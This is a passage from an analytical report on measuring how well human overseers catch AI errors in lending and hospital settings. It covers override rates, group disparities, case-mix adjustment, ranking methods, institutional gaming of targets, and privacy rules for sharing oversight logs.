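Many high-side overrides may reflect new information or lender policy rather than disagreement with the software. An underwriter may refuse a loan because the applicant's income could not be verified or because the property's valuation came in low. If someone had entered the corrected figures, the software might have recommended refusal too. Lenders also apply their own stricter standards, known as overlays. To separate these cases from real disagreement, a benchmark would need the software's recommendation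 on the final data and a code for any overlay.

HMDA data show how often lenders override recommendations in each direction, and whether they do so equally often for different groups of applicants. Researchers cannot calculate detection or false override rates from the data because they do not include whether borrowers repaid.

### Differences between groups of applicants

Bhutta and colleagues report how often lenders and software disagreed for each group, but not in which direction. The split can be calculated because high-side overrides raise the lender's refusal rate above the software's, and low-side overrides lower it. For Black applicants, the software recommended refusing 14% of applications, lenders refused 18%, and the two disagreed on 15%. High-side and low-side overrides therefore add up to 15% of applications and differ by 4 percentage points, so they are 9.5% and 5.5% respectively.

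| Applicants | Software recommends refusal | Lender refuses | High-side overrides, as a share of recommended approvals | Low-side overrides, as a share of recommended refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5% | 8% | 6% | 50% |
| Black | 14% | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Hispanic | 7% | 11% | 8% | 43% |
| Asian | 5% | 10% | 7% | 30% |

The published rates are whole percentages, so some of the low-side figures could be off by more than ten points. Even so, they show that the comparison between Black and White applicants depends heavily on the denominator. Among applicants the software recommended refusing, lenders probably made exceptions more often for White applicants. Lenders look more lenient towards Black applicants when low-side overrides are measured as a share of all applications (5.5%, against 2.5% for White applicants), but only because the software recommended refusing more Black applicants.

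These differences don't prove discrimination, because the groups also differed in credit scores, debts and deposits. The overall gap in refusal rates between Black and White applicants was about 9 percentage points. It fell to 4.3 points when Bhutta and colleagues compared applicants with the same software recommendation, and to 2 points when they also accounted for the other risk factors in the data. After the same adjustments, the gap with White applicants was 1.4 points for Asian applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic applicants. Minority applicants remained more likely to be refused whatever the software's recommendation.

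Part of the remaining gap may reflect risk factors that HMDA data leave out, such as an applicant's savings. The software isn't given applicants' race, yet it recommended refusing Black applicants 1.5 points more often than White applicants who looked the same in the data, so it must have been responding to something the researchers couldn't see. This explanation is weaker for Hispanic and Asian applicants, because the software's unexplained gap for them was close to zero.

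Bhutta and colleagues also came close to benchmarking individual lenders by estimating the unexplained gap at each of the 100 largest. For each of the three minority groups, at least 85 lenders had a gap above zero and at least ten had a gap of 4 points or more. But ranking lenders by this gap would partly rank them by strictness, because the gap for Black applicants averaged 0.7 points at the least strict third of lenders and 3.8 points at the strictest third. Stricter lenders also tended to have fewer late payments than their borrowers' recorded risks predicted, which suggests that they were screening for real risks.

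In 1999 the US Justice Department sued Deposit Guaranty National Bank, in Mississippi, over home improvement loans, alleging that the bank let its staff override credit scores in ways that favoured white applicants over comparable Black applicants. The bank settled. A lender that checked only its score for bias would miss this kind of discrimination, which can occur through overrides even when the score treats everyone alike.

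Human review can make outcomes more or less fair. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers how lenders review predictions that the model marks as uncertain. Approving someone after an uncertain negative prediction is the override most likely to help under-represented groups, since the training data may include few people like them. Refusing someone after an uncertain positive prediction can leave them worse off than if nobody had reviewed the case. A few reviewers are both more accurate and fairer than the model, but nobody has found a way to identify them in advance.

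### Whether overseers correct a discriminatory system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist biased advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public play applicants. In the banking version, each received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. They then trained two AI models to predict who would repay well. The "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

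Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times. Some had no AI, some had advice from the fair model and some had advice from the generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The banking professionals earned money based on how much one of the applicants they chose had repaid.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

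Yet the advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, which favoured men, they discriminated against women. A high override rate therefore does not guarantee protection against a biased system, because overseers can reject much of its advice and still shift in its direction.

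In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Participants chose between two people with a few euros at stake, whereas a bank approves or refuses a single applicant, so the size of the effects may not carry over to a bank.

The experiment avoided the selective labels problem. Every applicant had already decided how much to repay, so the researchers knew how much those who were not chosen would have repaid. Gaudeul and colleagues did not report detection and false override rates, but it should be possible to calculate both from the data they published.

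### Whether discretion improves lending

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) also tested human discretion in real credit decisions, at 428 companies that sell goods on credit to other businesses. All used an AI model from Credit2B, a credit information company, that recommended a credit limit for each customer. (Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.) In November 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the companies a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit.

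After the change, the gap between recommended and actual lending grew 18% more among companies with the slider than among the others, and the share of their lending that became overdue fell 13% more. Because the slider was assigned randomly, the extra discretion probably caused the improvement. But the study followed payments for only two months after the month of the change, and suppliers may know their customers better than a bank does.

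The benefit was limited to private customers with no social media accounts, about which little public information existed. For public companies, and for private firms that used social media, the companies without the slider did just as well. When several suppliers competed for a customer, discretion made late payment worse. Total orders also grew much faster at companies with the slider, so some may have accepted more risk to win sales. A benchmark based only on late payments would count those decisions as mistakes.

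The software did not save the slider's movements, so Costello and colleagues had to infer overrides from the amounts lent. Their method shows whether giving people more discretion helps on average, but not which overrides were right.

*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones. This is compatible with the more favourable result for human judgement from Costello and colleagues, who added human discretion to an algorithm rather than comparing people with one.

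Officers' knowledge and incentives may explain much of the difference. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) examined small-business loans at a financial technology company where officers saw an AI recommendation before deciding. Officers added more profit when they used more soft information, such as impressions that are hard to enter in a form, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's.

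ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question AI recommendations. A bank could therefore improve its results by changing its instructions to loan officers, without replacing them or the model.

### When a score legally counts as the decision

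In the European Union, a credit score can itself count as an automated decision, depending on how closely the lender follows it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A woman whose loan application had failed after SCHUFA gave her a poor score asked the company how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but refused to reveal how it weighted her data, because it considered the weighting a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

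The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in the law, because the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not have made the decision, and the lender usually would not know how the score worked. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

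The Court did not say how often a lender must depart from a score to avoid this result. Low-side overrides are the most relevant evidence, since they show what happens to people with poor scores. In the invented bank at the start of this section, officers approved 60 of the 300 applicants below the cut-off, so a low score did not always lead to refusal. If they had approved only three, the bank would find it much harder to argue that its officers really made the decisions.

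The overall override rate could be misleading. If a bank's officers refused 95 applicants above the cut-off and approved nobody below it, its override rate would be 9.5%, the same as the invented bank's, but every low score would lead to refusal. If officers rarely approve applicants below the cut-off, planting some wrong refusals among their cases could help show whether they are accepting refusals without scrutiny or the score is usually right.

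Under the ruling, whether Article 22 covers a credit bureau's score depends on how lenders use it, but the lenders hold the records of their overrides. To find out whether its score is covered, a bureau would need low-side override figures from each lender it supplies.

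## Comparing institutions and sectors fairly

A hospital with a higher detection rate than its neighbour may still have weaker oversight. Its software may make mistakes that are easier to spot, or its staff may have been lucky in a small sample. People comparing hospital death rates have faced similar difficulties since Florence Nightingale published hers in the nineteenth century. According to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, she foresaw the problems critics still raise: too little allowance for the type of patient, manipulated data and reliance on a single measure.

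### Adjusting for case mix

Case mix is the kinds of cases an institution handles and how difficult they are. Almost any clinician would dismiss a sepsis alert based on another patient's blood test, but few would notice one caused by a slightly faulty sensor. Suppose that, across many hospitals, clinicians catch 80% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones. The table applies these reference rates to two hospitals that each had 100 wrong AI outputs.

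| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 80 | 20 |
| Hard errors | 20 | 80 |
| Errors caught | 66 | 44 |
| Errors caught at the reference rates | 70 | 40 |
| Ratio of actual to expected | 0.94 | 1.10 |

Hospital 1 caught 66% of errors and Hospital 2 caught 44%, but adjusting for difficulty reverses their order. Clinicians working at the reference rates would have caught 64 of Hospital 1's easy errors and 6 of its hard ones, a total of 70, so its actual count of 66 is slightly lower than expected. At Hospital 2 they would have caught 16 easy errors and 24 hard ones, a total of 40, so its actual count of 44 is slightly higher than expected.

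This method, indirect standardisation, is the usual way to adjust hospital death rates. Each ratio compares one hospital with the reference, so comparing two hospitals' ratios can be misleading. If clinicians at both hospitals caught 90% of easy errors and 20% of hard ones, they would be equally good, but Hospital 1 would catch 76 errors against 70 expected, a ratio of 1.09, and Hospital 2 would catch 34 against 40, or 0.85. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) gives a similar example, in which two hospitals have the same death rate as each other for every type of patient but score 105 and 112.

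*Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* (Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer, 2021) sets out five requirements for a fair measure. When the reference rates come from outside data, the standardized mortality ratio meets only two: it worsens whenever the death rate rises in any group of patients the hospital treats, and it doesn't depend on the hospital's size. It can even rank a hospital below one that does worse for every type of patient. When the reference rates come from the hospitals being compared, the ratio meets none of the five.

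Direct standardisation avoids this problem by applying each hospital's own rates to one common mix of cases. With half easy and half hard errors, the two equally good hospitals above would both score 55%. But each hospital needs enough errors of every kind to calculate its rates. Nicholl and colleagues describe a hospital that admits no children and has death rates 20% higher than another's for adults and for the elderly. A careless calculation treats its death rate for children as zero, which makes the hospital look 20% better.

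Their solution is to predict each patient's risk, sort patients into about ten risk bands and compare hospitals band by band. When they tried this on about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals, the results were very similar to those from indirect standardisation. Indirect standardisation, which is simpler, may therefore be good enough when hospitals have broadly similar caseloads. It does badly in the example above because the two caseloads are opposites.

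A benchmark of oversight could use bands of difficulty in the same way, but someone would have to grade the errors. If hospitals graded their own, one that called more of its errors hard would lower its expected catches and raise its ratio. Honest differences in labelling can also distort the comparison. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* gives the example of two identical unconscious stroke patients, one labelled as a stroke and the other as a faint, where adjusting for the diagnosis would increase the bias. The study instead adjusts for blood test results and vital signs, which are harder to manipulate. For oversight, an outside panel could review a sample of errors from every hospital, mixed with correct outputs. The share of the panel that noticed each error would measure its difficulty.

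Adjustment can also go too far. Clinicians who review 400 alerts in a shift will probably catch fewer errors than those who review 40, but adjusting for workload would excuse a hospital that chose to overload its staff. A benchmark should adjust for what the hospital can't control, such as how ill its patients are. Even then, the remaining differences may have causes other than quality of care. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* calls attributing all of them to quality of care the "case-mix adjustment fallacy".

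### Allowing for chance

To estimate a detection rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, an institution needs about 96 known AI errors:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5/0.1² ≈ 96

If 2% of outputs are wrong, finding 96 errors means checking about 4,800 reviewed decisions. Halving the margin of error to 5 points would take four times as many, or about 19,200. When two institutions are compared, both figures are uncertain, so the margin on the difference is wider, at about 14 points with 96 errors each.

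The adjustment reverses the order of the two hospitals in the table, but the figures don't show that Hospital 2 has better overseers. Each hospital caught about four more or fewer errors than expected, and chance alone would typically move the count by that much.

A league table would still rank one above the other. *Benchmarking survival outcomes* describes an alternative, the funnel plot, proposed by the statistician David Spiegelhalter. Each institution is a dot. Its height is the ratio of observed to expected results, and its horizontal position is the precision of the measurement, which depends mainly on the number of cases. Curved lines mark how far an institution's result could differ from the benchmark by chance. They are far apart for small institutions and close together for large ones, which gives the plot its funnel shape.

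*Do expanded seven-day NHS services improve clinical outcomes?* places the lines at two and three standard deviations from the benchmark, so that about 95% and 99.8% of institutions performing at the benchmark should fall between them. For a benchmark detection rate of 50%, the limits would be:

| Known AI errors | Within two standard deviations | Within three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30–70% | 20–80% |
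| 100 | 40–60% | 35–65% |
| 400 | 45–55% | 42.5–57.5% |

A detection rate of 38% would be unremarkable if based on 25 errors, worth a closer look if based on 100 and clearly below the benchmark if based on 400. The outer limits help when a regulator compares many institutions at once. If 200 banks all performed exactly at the benchmark, about ten would fall outside the inner limits by chance, but on average fewer than one would fall outside the outer limits.

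Funnel plots also work for measures of what staff do, which are closer to oversight than death rates are. *Funnel plots, performance variation and the Myocardial Infarction National Audit Project 2003–2004* (Gale, Roberts and colleagues, 2006) used them to compare how quickly 230 hospitals gave heart attack patients clot-dissolving drugs and how often they prescribed aspirin.

A credit union that finds ten AI errors a year would need almost ten years to reach 96. By then, it would probably have different software and different staff. It could publish a joint figure with other credit unions that use the same software, but a regulator couldn't tell from that figure which of them had a problem. A compromise, known as partial pooling, is to combine an institution's own rate with the average for similar institutions:

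estimate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × group average

w = (variance of true rates between institutions)/(that variance + variance due to chance)

Suppose the group average is 50% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the credit union catches two errors out of ten, w is about 0.29, and its estimated detection rate is 41% instead of 20%. If it catches 20 out of 100, w is 0.8 and the estimate is 26%. These estimates are usually closer to the truth than the raw rates, but they make a small lender with very poor oversight look nearly average. A regulator looking for dangerous cases should therefore also see the raw counts.

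Giving every institution the same test cases, as the PERFORMS sets do for mammogram readers, avoids much of this difficulty because the organisers decide how many errors each institution faces.

### From a hospital to a bank

Adjustment works within a sector because, for example, hospitals using the same sepsis software face broadly similar errors. But a hospital and a bank differ in ways that no reference rate can adjust for.

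| | Sepsis alerts | Loan recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Minutes or hours | Usually hours or days |
| Reversibility | A missed case can kill, but doctors can stop unnecessary antibiotics | A refused applicant can try elsewhere, but may have lost the house |
| Who bears the harm | The patient, whichever mistake the clinician makes | The applicant after a wrong refusal, and mainly the bank after a wrong approval |
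| Outcomes | Visible for every patient, but treatment changes them | Visible only for approved loans |
| How often the AI errs | Most alerts may be false | Depends on the cut-off and on what counts as wrong |

Some of these differences affect what counts as catching an error. A clinician who recognises a missed case of sepsis six hours late may no longer be able to help, while a loan officer who corrects a wrong refusal the next morning has usually prevented the harm. Other differences affect the motivation to look for errors. A bank loses its own money on wrong approvals, so it has more reason to look for those than for wrong refusals, even if nobody publishes its detection rate.

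The override rate is the least suitable measure for comparing sectors because it depends on how often the AI is wrong. The sepsis model's alerts were wrong in about 86% of hospital stays, so a perfect overseer would have overridden about 86% of them, while a perfect loan officer at a bank where 2% of recommendations were wrong would override 2%.

**Detection of seeded errors** is defined the same way for banks and hospitals, but the errors aren't equally difficult to catch. A bank whose officers catch 80% of the repaid debts that software has counted by mistake isn't necessarily better at oversight than a hospital whose clinicians catch 50% of subtle false alerts. Dividing each result by its sector's average doesn't help, because a hospital that scores 1.10 times the hospital average could still miss most errors if all hospitals did badly. Planting a few errors that could occur in either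 sector, such as a score based on another person's records, would allow a fair comparison, but only on one narrow skill.

**Errors removed per error added** shows whether review is worth having. It is the product of two parts:

errors removed/errors added = (h/f) × e/(1 − e)

The number of errors overseers remove for each one they add depends on both their skill and the software's error rate. Overseers who catch 50% of wrong outputs and override 5% of correct ones remove ten errors for each one they add if half the outputs are wrong. They remove 1.1 if 10% are wrong, and only 0.2 if 2% are. A hospital could therefore have a much higher ratio than a bank with equally skilled overseers, because the hospital's software is wrong more often. The ratio is also unstable when overseers add few errors, and infinite when they add none, so an institution should publish both counts. In any institution,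 at least for yes-or-no decisions, review reduces the number of errors if the ratio is above one and increases it if the ratio is below one.

**Harm-weighted benefit** seems to put both sectors on a single scale, but it is better suited to deciding where to spend money on oversight than to judging who does it well. Suppose review prevents five missed cases of sepsis per 1,000 decisions at a hospital and 30 wrong refusals per 1,000 at a bank. Ignoring any errors that review adds, the hospital ranks higher if a missed case of sepsis is more than six times as harmful as a wrong refusal, and most people would probably agree that it is. The ranking would then reflect the higher stakes in medicine, even if the bank's officers were catching nearly every error they could.

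**Group disparities** are easier to compare because each institution serves as its own reference. If loan officers catch 60% of wrong refusals for men and 45% for women, that 15-point gap means much the same as a 15-point gap in a hospital. But the gap could partly reflect differences in how hard the errors were to spot. Measuring it also takes a lot of data. Even with 96 known errors for each sex, a 15-point gap is barely larger than chance could produce. A bank could also close the gap by catching fewer errors for men, so it should publish the rate for each group as well as the difference.

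### Is oversight too dependent on context to compare?

Langer and colleagues warn in their paper on compliance testing that results may not carry over between settings. They also point out that riskier uses may need more oversight and that public bodies may face stricter requirements than private companies. On this view, a common score for a hospital and a bank would compare oversight that has to meet different requirements. Gaube and colleagues partly agree, saying that any use of their template for describing oversight will reflect an organisation's legal duties, technical maturity and culture, and that criteria for compliance are hard to make testable.

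But their framework also contains the best reply. They judge oversight in every field by the harm it prevents, and they treat monitoring as the same basic task everywhere: gathering evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. The same template also worked in all four fields they tried.

This reply shows that the same questions make sense in different sectors, but not that the answers can be compared on one scale. A hospital and a bank can both calculate d′, which measures how well overseers tell wrong outputs from right ones, but a d′ of 2 might be excellent when the outputs concern faint tumours and poor when they concern repaid debts.

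The objection that institutions differ too much to compare is weaker within a sector. An intensive care unit and a rural clinic also differ in risks, skills and resources, yet people still compare hospitals after adjusting for such differences. Context makes a comparison unfair when nobody has measured how difficult each institution's errors are to catch. Two banks can measure this by giving their officers the same test cases. A bank and a hospital could do so only for the few kinds of error they share.

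### One score or several

Publishers of rankings like to combine measures into one score because readers find it easy to use, but the result depends heavily on the weights. In the earlier example, institution A's overseers caught 40% of errors and wrongly overrode 1.1% of correct outputs, while B's caught 50% and wrongly overrode 4.1%. A score that gave equal weight to catching errors and leaving correct outputs alone would rank B first. A would rank first only if the weight on catching errors were below about 23%. The score also leaves out how often the software was wrong, so readers could not tell from it that review at B added more errors than it removed.

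Hospital ratings show how much the choice of weights matters. The US government gives hospitals between one and five stars, based on measures of deaths, safety, readmissions, patients' experience and timely care. In *Simulating the Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings With Random Measure Weights*, Pollock, Ubl and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores of 2,700 hospitals 100,000 times, each time with random weights on the 45 measures. Almost half of the hospitals (47.7%) reached the top tenth at least once, but only 9% did so in at least half of the simulations. No hospital was in the top tenth on at least half of the individual measures, and the median hospital was in the top tenth on only three.

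Random weights are a severe test, since nobody would choose most of them. Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2022), in *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings Using the Current Technical Specification*, tried only alternatives they considered reasonable, and on average about half of 3,339 hospitals still changed star rating. Giving equal weight to the five areas of quality moved hospitals by an average of 2.6 places out of 100, but changed the rating of 24.5% of them. Many hospitals are close to a boundary between ratings, so a small change can add or remove a star.

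Large differences were more robust. On average, 79% of hospitals with four or five stars kept at least four. *Composite measures of quality of health care* also describes some studies in which rankings changed substantially with the method, and others in which different methods gave closely related results. A single score may therefore be enough to separate the best institutions from the worst, but not to separate institutions with adjacent ranks.

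Chance also makes ratings unstable. *The problem with composite indicators* (Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos, 2018) cites simulations in which about 30% of US hospitals would change their star rating from one year to the next by chance alone. Longer reporting periods make ratings more reliable, but slower to show whether efforts to improve have worked.

A profile would give the AI error rate, detection rate and false override rate separately, each with its margin of error, along with any gaps between groups. A profile takes more effort to read, and an institution can still advertise whichever figure makes it look best. Barclay and colleagues (2018) discuss several remedies, including a web page where readers choose the weights and immediately see the new ranking.

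### What published targets do to behaviour

A bank's published detection rate could fall because the bank improved its software. Suppose the software makes 80 easy and 20 hard errors, and officers working at the reference rates catch 70 of the 100. The bank then fixes a fault that caused 60 of the easy errors. Its officers, working at the same rates, now catch 22 of the remaining 40. The detection rate falls from 70% to 55%, even though the number of missed errors falls from 30 to 18. Case-mix adjustment would correct for this, but publishing only an unadjusted headline rate could give banks a reason to leave easy errors in place.

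There is plenty of evidence from health care that institutions respond to targets in unhelpful ways. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* found that hospitals gamed a government target for shorter stays and got better at it the longer the target lasted. Senior managers' strategies may have mattered far more than the morals of frontline staff. An institution's oversight figures would likewise depend on its managers, who choose the software's settings, which staff are on duty and which cases to test.

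*Changes in Patient Experiences and Assessment of Gaming Among Large Clinician Practices* found that large US medical practices were more likely to choose to have patient survey results count towards their performance pay if they had already done well on them. Compulsory publication of those results was not associated with better scores after two to three years. If a benchmark let banks choose between reporting a detection rate and an override rate, many would probably choose whichever made them look better, which a fixed set of measures would prevent.

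Some institutions may avoid difficult cases when their results are published. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a survey of heart surgeons in New York, where the state published the results of bypass surgery. For a high-risk patient, 66% said they would be less likely to perform a bypass than an equally risky operation whose results weren't published. A bank could similarly take self-employed applicants out of its automated system because the software often makes wrong decisions about them. Those applicants might then get a more careful manual review, or a quick refusal that the figures no longer included. The bank should therefore publish how many cases it excludes and what happens to them.

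Hospitals can also improve an adjusted figure by changing how they describe their patients. *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity* cites a drastic rise between 2006 and 2013 in the share of UK hospital deaths recorded under palliative care. Coding patients this way can raise a hospital's expected number of deaths and so make its mortality ratio look better, although some of the rise may reflect more complete records. In an oversight benchmark, institutions could similarly label missed errors as hard to detect or record false overrides as the patient's preference.

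Institutions could easily game seeded-error tests if they ran the tests themselves. They could plant obvious mistakes, warn staff that a test was coming or give the test to their best officers. An outside body could prevent much of this by choosing the cases, dates and officers. It would also have to publish the false override rate, to expose officers who override everything.

If several organisations ranked oversight by different methods, institutions might advertise whichever ranking rated them best. Hospitals in the US can already do this. In 2015, researchers compared four national hospital rating systems, from U.S. News & World Report, Consumer Reports, Healthgrades and the Leapfrog Group. No hospital was a high performer in all four, and only 10% of the 844 that one system rated highly received a high rating from another, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Which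 hospitals are best or worst?* The systems are partly designed to measure different things. Leapfrog concentrates on safety, while U.S. News uses death rates and reputation among doctors, as Pollock and colleagues explain.

Institutions that refuse to take part are also hard to treat fairly. In 2024, Leapfrog changed how it graded hospitals that had not answered its voluntary survey. It gave more weight to the low scores it assigned in place of missing data on four of its 32 measures. Five Florida hospitals with D or F grades sued. In March 2026, a federal judge ruled that the method had "no scientific basis" and unfairly penalised hospitals that didn't take part, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog ordered to remove safety grades for 5 Tenet hospitals*. The judge also said the trial evidence had not settled whether the assigned scores meaningfully changed the grades. Leapfrog's chief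 executive, Leah Binder, replied that ratings organisations commonly fill in missing scores.

In May 2026, Leapfrog gave no grade to about 450 hospitals that had not participated, as Mayer (2026) reports in *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades*. Florida's attorney general is now suing Leapfrog and Binder over failing scores for hospitals that didn't participate, according to LaPointe (2026) in *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over ‘bogus’ hospital grades*.

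Ignoring missing data can be unfair in the other direction. Barclay and colleagues noted in 2018 that hospitals reporting on more areas of quality did systematically worse in the government's star ratings. They could not tell whether those hospitals were worse or whether the method favoured hospitals that reported less. A voluntary benchmark of oversight would probably attract the institutions that expected to do well, which would make the average look too good. Its organisers could list the others as "did not report" instead of scoring them, and publish what share of the sector had taken part. A regulator with the power to require figures from every bank could avoid the problem.

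## Privacy and confidentiality when institutions share oversight data

Even a regulator that could require oversight figures from every bank would have to choose between totals and individual records. Totals reveal little about anyone, but outsiders can't check them or adjust them for anything the institution didn't count separately. Individual records allow outsiders to do both, but each record reveals information about the patient or applicant, the overseer, the institution and the AI vendor.

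### Whom a shared log exposes

| Party | What the log can reveal | Main limits on sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Patient or applicant | Illnesses, debts and the decision | GDPR, US health and financial privacy law |
| Overseer | Overrides, speed and missed errors | GDPR, national employment law |
| Institution | Failures and lending policy | Patient-safety privilege, bank supervision rules, competition law |
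| AI vendor | Error rates, thresholds and how the model responds to inputs | Trade-secret law, contracts |

The GDPR covers information about anyone who can be identified, so it still applies to a patient's record after her name is deleted if the other details point to her. The regulation gives health data extra protection. Data about a borrower's debts doesn't get that protection, but a bank still needs a lawful basis to share it.

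In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to hospitals and health insurers, while banks have separate privacy rules. A hospital may share records once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier, including all dates more precise than the year. But this removes the time of each alert, which institutions need for a fair comparison. The hospital can keep the times if an expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small. It can also share a "limited data set", which may include dates, for research and certain other purposes if the recipient signs an agreement.

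Oversight logs also record the overseer's performance. Under the EDPS checklist, an institution would record an operator's overrides, reaction times and accuracy on injected anomalies. Noori and colleagues' MedLog proposal would identify US clinicians by their National Provider Identifier, which anyone can look up. Using a code instead would be safer, but if only one doctor was on duty, colleagues could still recognise them from the time of the entry.

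Under the GDPR, logs that identify an overseer are her personal data. Her employer can rarely rely on her consent, because she may not feel free to refuse. Germany also gives works councils a say over technology that can monitor employees' performance. US law is looser, although some states, including New York, require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. The European Data Protection Supervisor wants failures to lead to systemic reviews instead of scapegoating, and operators to be able to halt a system without reprisal. Neither safeguard would help much if a shared log reached an overseer's next employer. A benchmark usually doesn't need her identity, because institutions can average even individual measures such as d′ before sharing them.

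A hospital's list of missed errors is potential evidence in a lawsuit. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 shields much of the material that hospitals prepare for specialised patient safety organisations. It does not shield ordinary medical records, and a hospital can't protect an existing log by sending a copy to such an organisation. Publishing protected results under hospitals' names would generally require their permission.

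US bank regulators treat their examination findings as their own property, so a bank can't publish them without permission, though it can usually publish its own business records. EU banking supervisors may generally disclose confidential information only in a summary that doesn't identify individual banks. The authority best placed to check a bank's figures may therefore be unable to publish them without a change in the law.

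Competition law matters because banks could use shared data to learn how strictly their rivals lend. Cut-off scores and refusal rates for each type of customer reveal a lot about this, whereas detection rates reveal little. Former US guidance on exchanges of price and cost data among health care providers offers a cautious model. It favoured surveys run by a third party, using data more than three months old, with at least five contributors to each statistic and none accounting for more than 25% of it. The authorities withdrew this guidance in 2023, so following it no longer guarantees protection from a competition-law challenge.

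Vendors have commercial reasons to object to institutions sharing oversight data. A log that pairs inputs with outputs could help a competitor copy a model, and a published error rate could drive away customers. Contracts may forbid disclosing either. A hospital or bank should therefore negotiate the right to share its oversight figures before it buys the system.

### Fairness and sensitive attributes

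An institution can't compare detection rates for different groups unless it knows who belongs to each group. US mortgage lenders collect applicants' race, ethnicity and sex for reporting under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, but the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally prohibit lenders from asking for this information for other consumer loans. A bank could therefore check whether its officers catch wrong refusals equally often for Black and white mortgage applicants, but it would lack the data to do the same for credit cards.

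A common workaround is to estimate ethnicity from surnames and addresses, but errors in the estimates can make real gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose officers catch 60% of wrong refusals for one group and 45% for another of equal size. If the estimates assign a random fifth of each group to the other, the measured rates will be 57% and 48%, and the gap will appear to be 9 points instead of 15.

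The EU's GDPR gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, religion and health, but not to data on sex or age. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process specially protected data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That exception covered a company that built a credit model but not a bank that only used it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, extends the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems.

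According to the preamble of the European Union's regulation, bias can also result from the actions of the organisation using a system. Loan officers' overrides are such actions, so the exception plausibly covers testing whether officers catch fewer wrong refusals for one ethnic group. However, neither the new article nor the explanation for it mentions human reviewers.

An organisation may process the data under this exception only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It must limit access, document its reasons and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. In January 2026, EU data protection authorities asked for the exception to remain clearly limited and apply only where strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review.

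Another condition bars the organisation from passing the sensitive data to other parties. A bank could therefore calculate a detection rate for each ethnic group and submit the totals, but it couldn't use this exception to send applicants' ethnic origins to a benchmark operator, so the operator couldn't recalculate the rates. The article doesn't require organisations to test for bias, and a bank that chose to do so would first have to obtain the information, which applicants might not want to give.

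### Suppressing small counts

The simplest protection is to withhold small numbers. If a hospital reports that staff on one ward missed a single wrong alert about a patient over 90, local people may work out who the patient and the clinician were. A rule against publishing counts below five would keep that figure out of the report.

Withheld figures are easy to work out if the table includes totals. Suppose a bank reports that its officers missed 46 wrong refusals, 43 of them for men, and withholds the figure for women. Anyone can subtract to find that it is three. The bank would have to withhold the men's figure too, or combine several months until both counts were large enough to publish. It must also compare each table with earlier ones, because a report for January to June and another for January to July together reveal the figures for July.

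The loss of information is greatest for rare errors and small groups. A hospital that missed one dangerous drug dose and a hospital that missed four would both leave the figure blank. Still, figures for very small groups can be misleading even when they are available. In the Bern pilot of MedLog, the gap in the model's accuracy between men and women briefly crossed a warning limit. Noori and colleagues think small numbers of patients in individual periods probably caused this. The pilot included only 64 women over 114 days, or about ten for each 18-day period they analysed.

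### Sending the query to each institution

Federated analysis lets institutions combine results without sharing their records. A coordinator writes a short program that counts caught errors, missed errors, false overrides and correct acceptances. Each institution runs the program on its own log, checks the result and returns only the totals. If three hospitals caught 40 of 100 errors, 90 of 120 and 5 of 20, the combined detection rate is 135 out of 240, or 56%.

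Noori and colleagues suggest federated or secure computation for combining MedLog records from several sites. With the federated approach, the coordinator can send follow-up queries after seeing the first results, but the hospitals still need to use the same definitions of a decision and an override.

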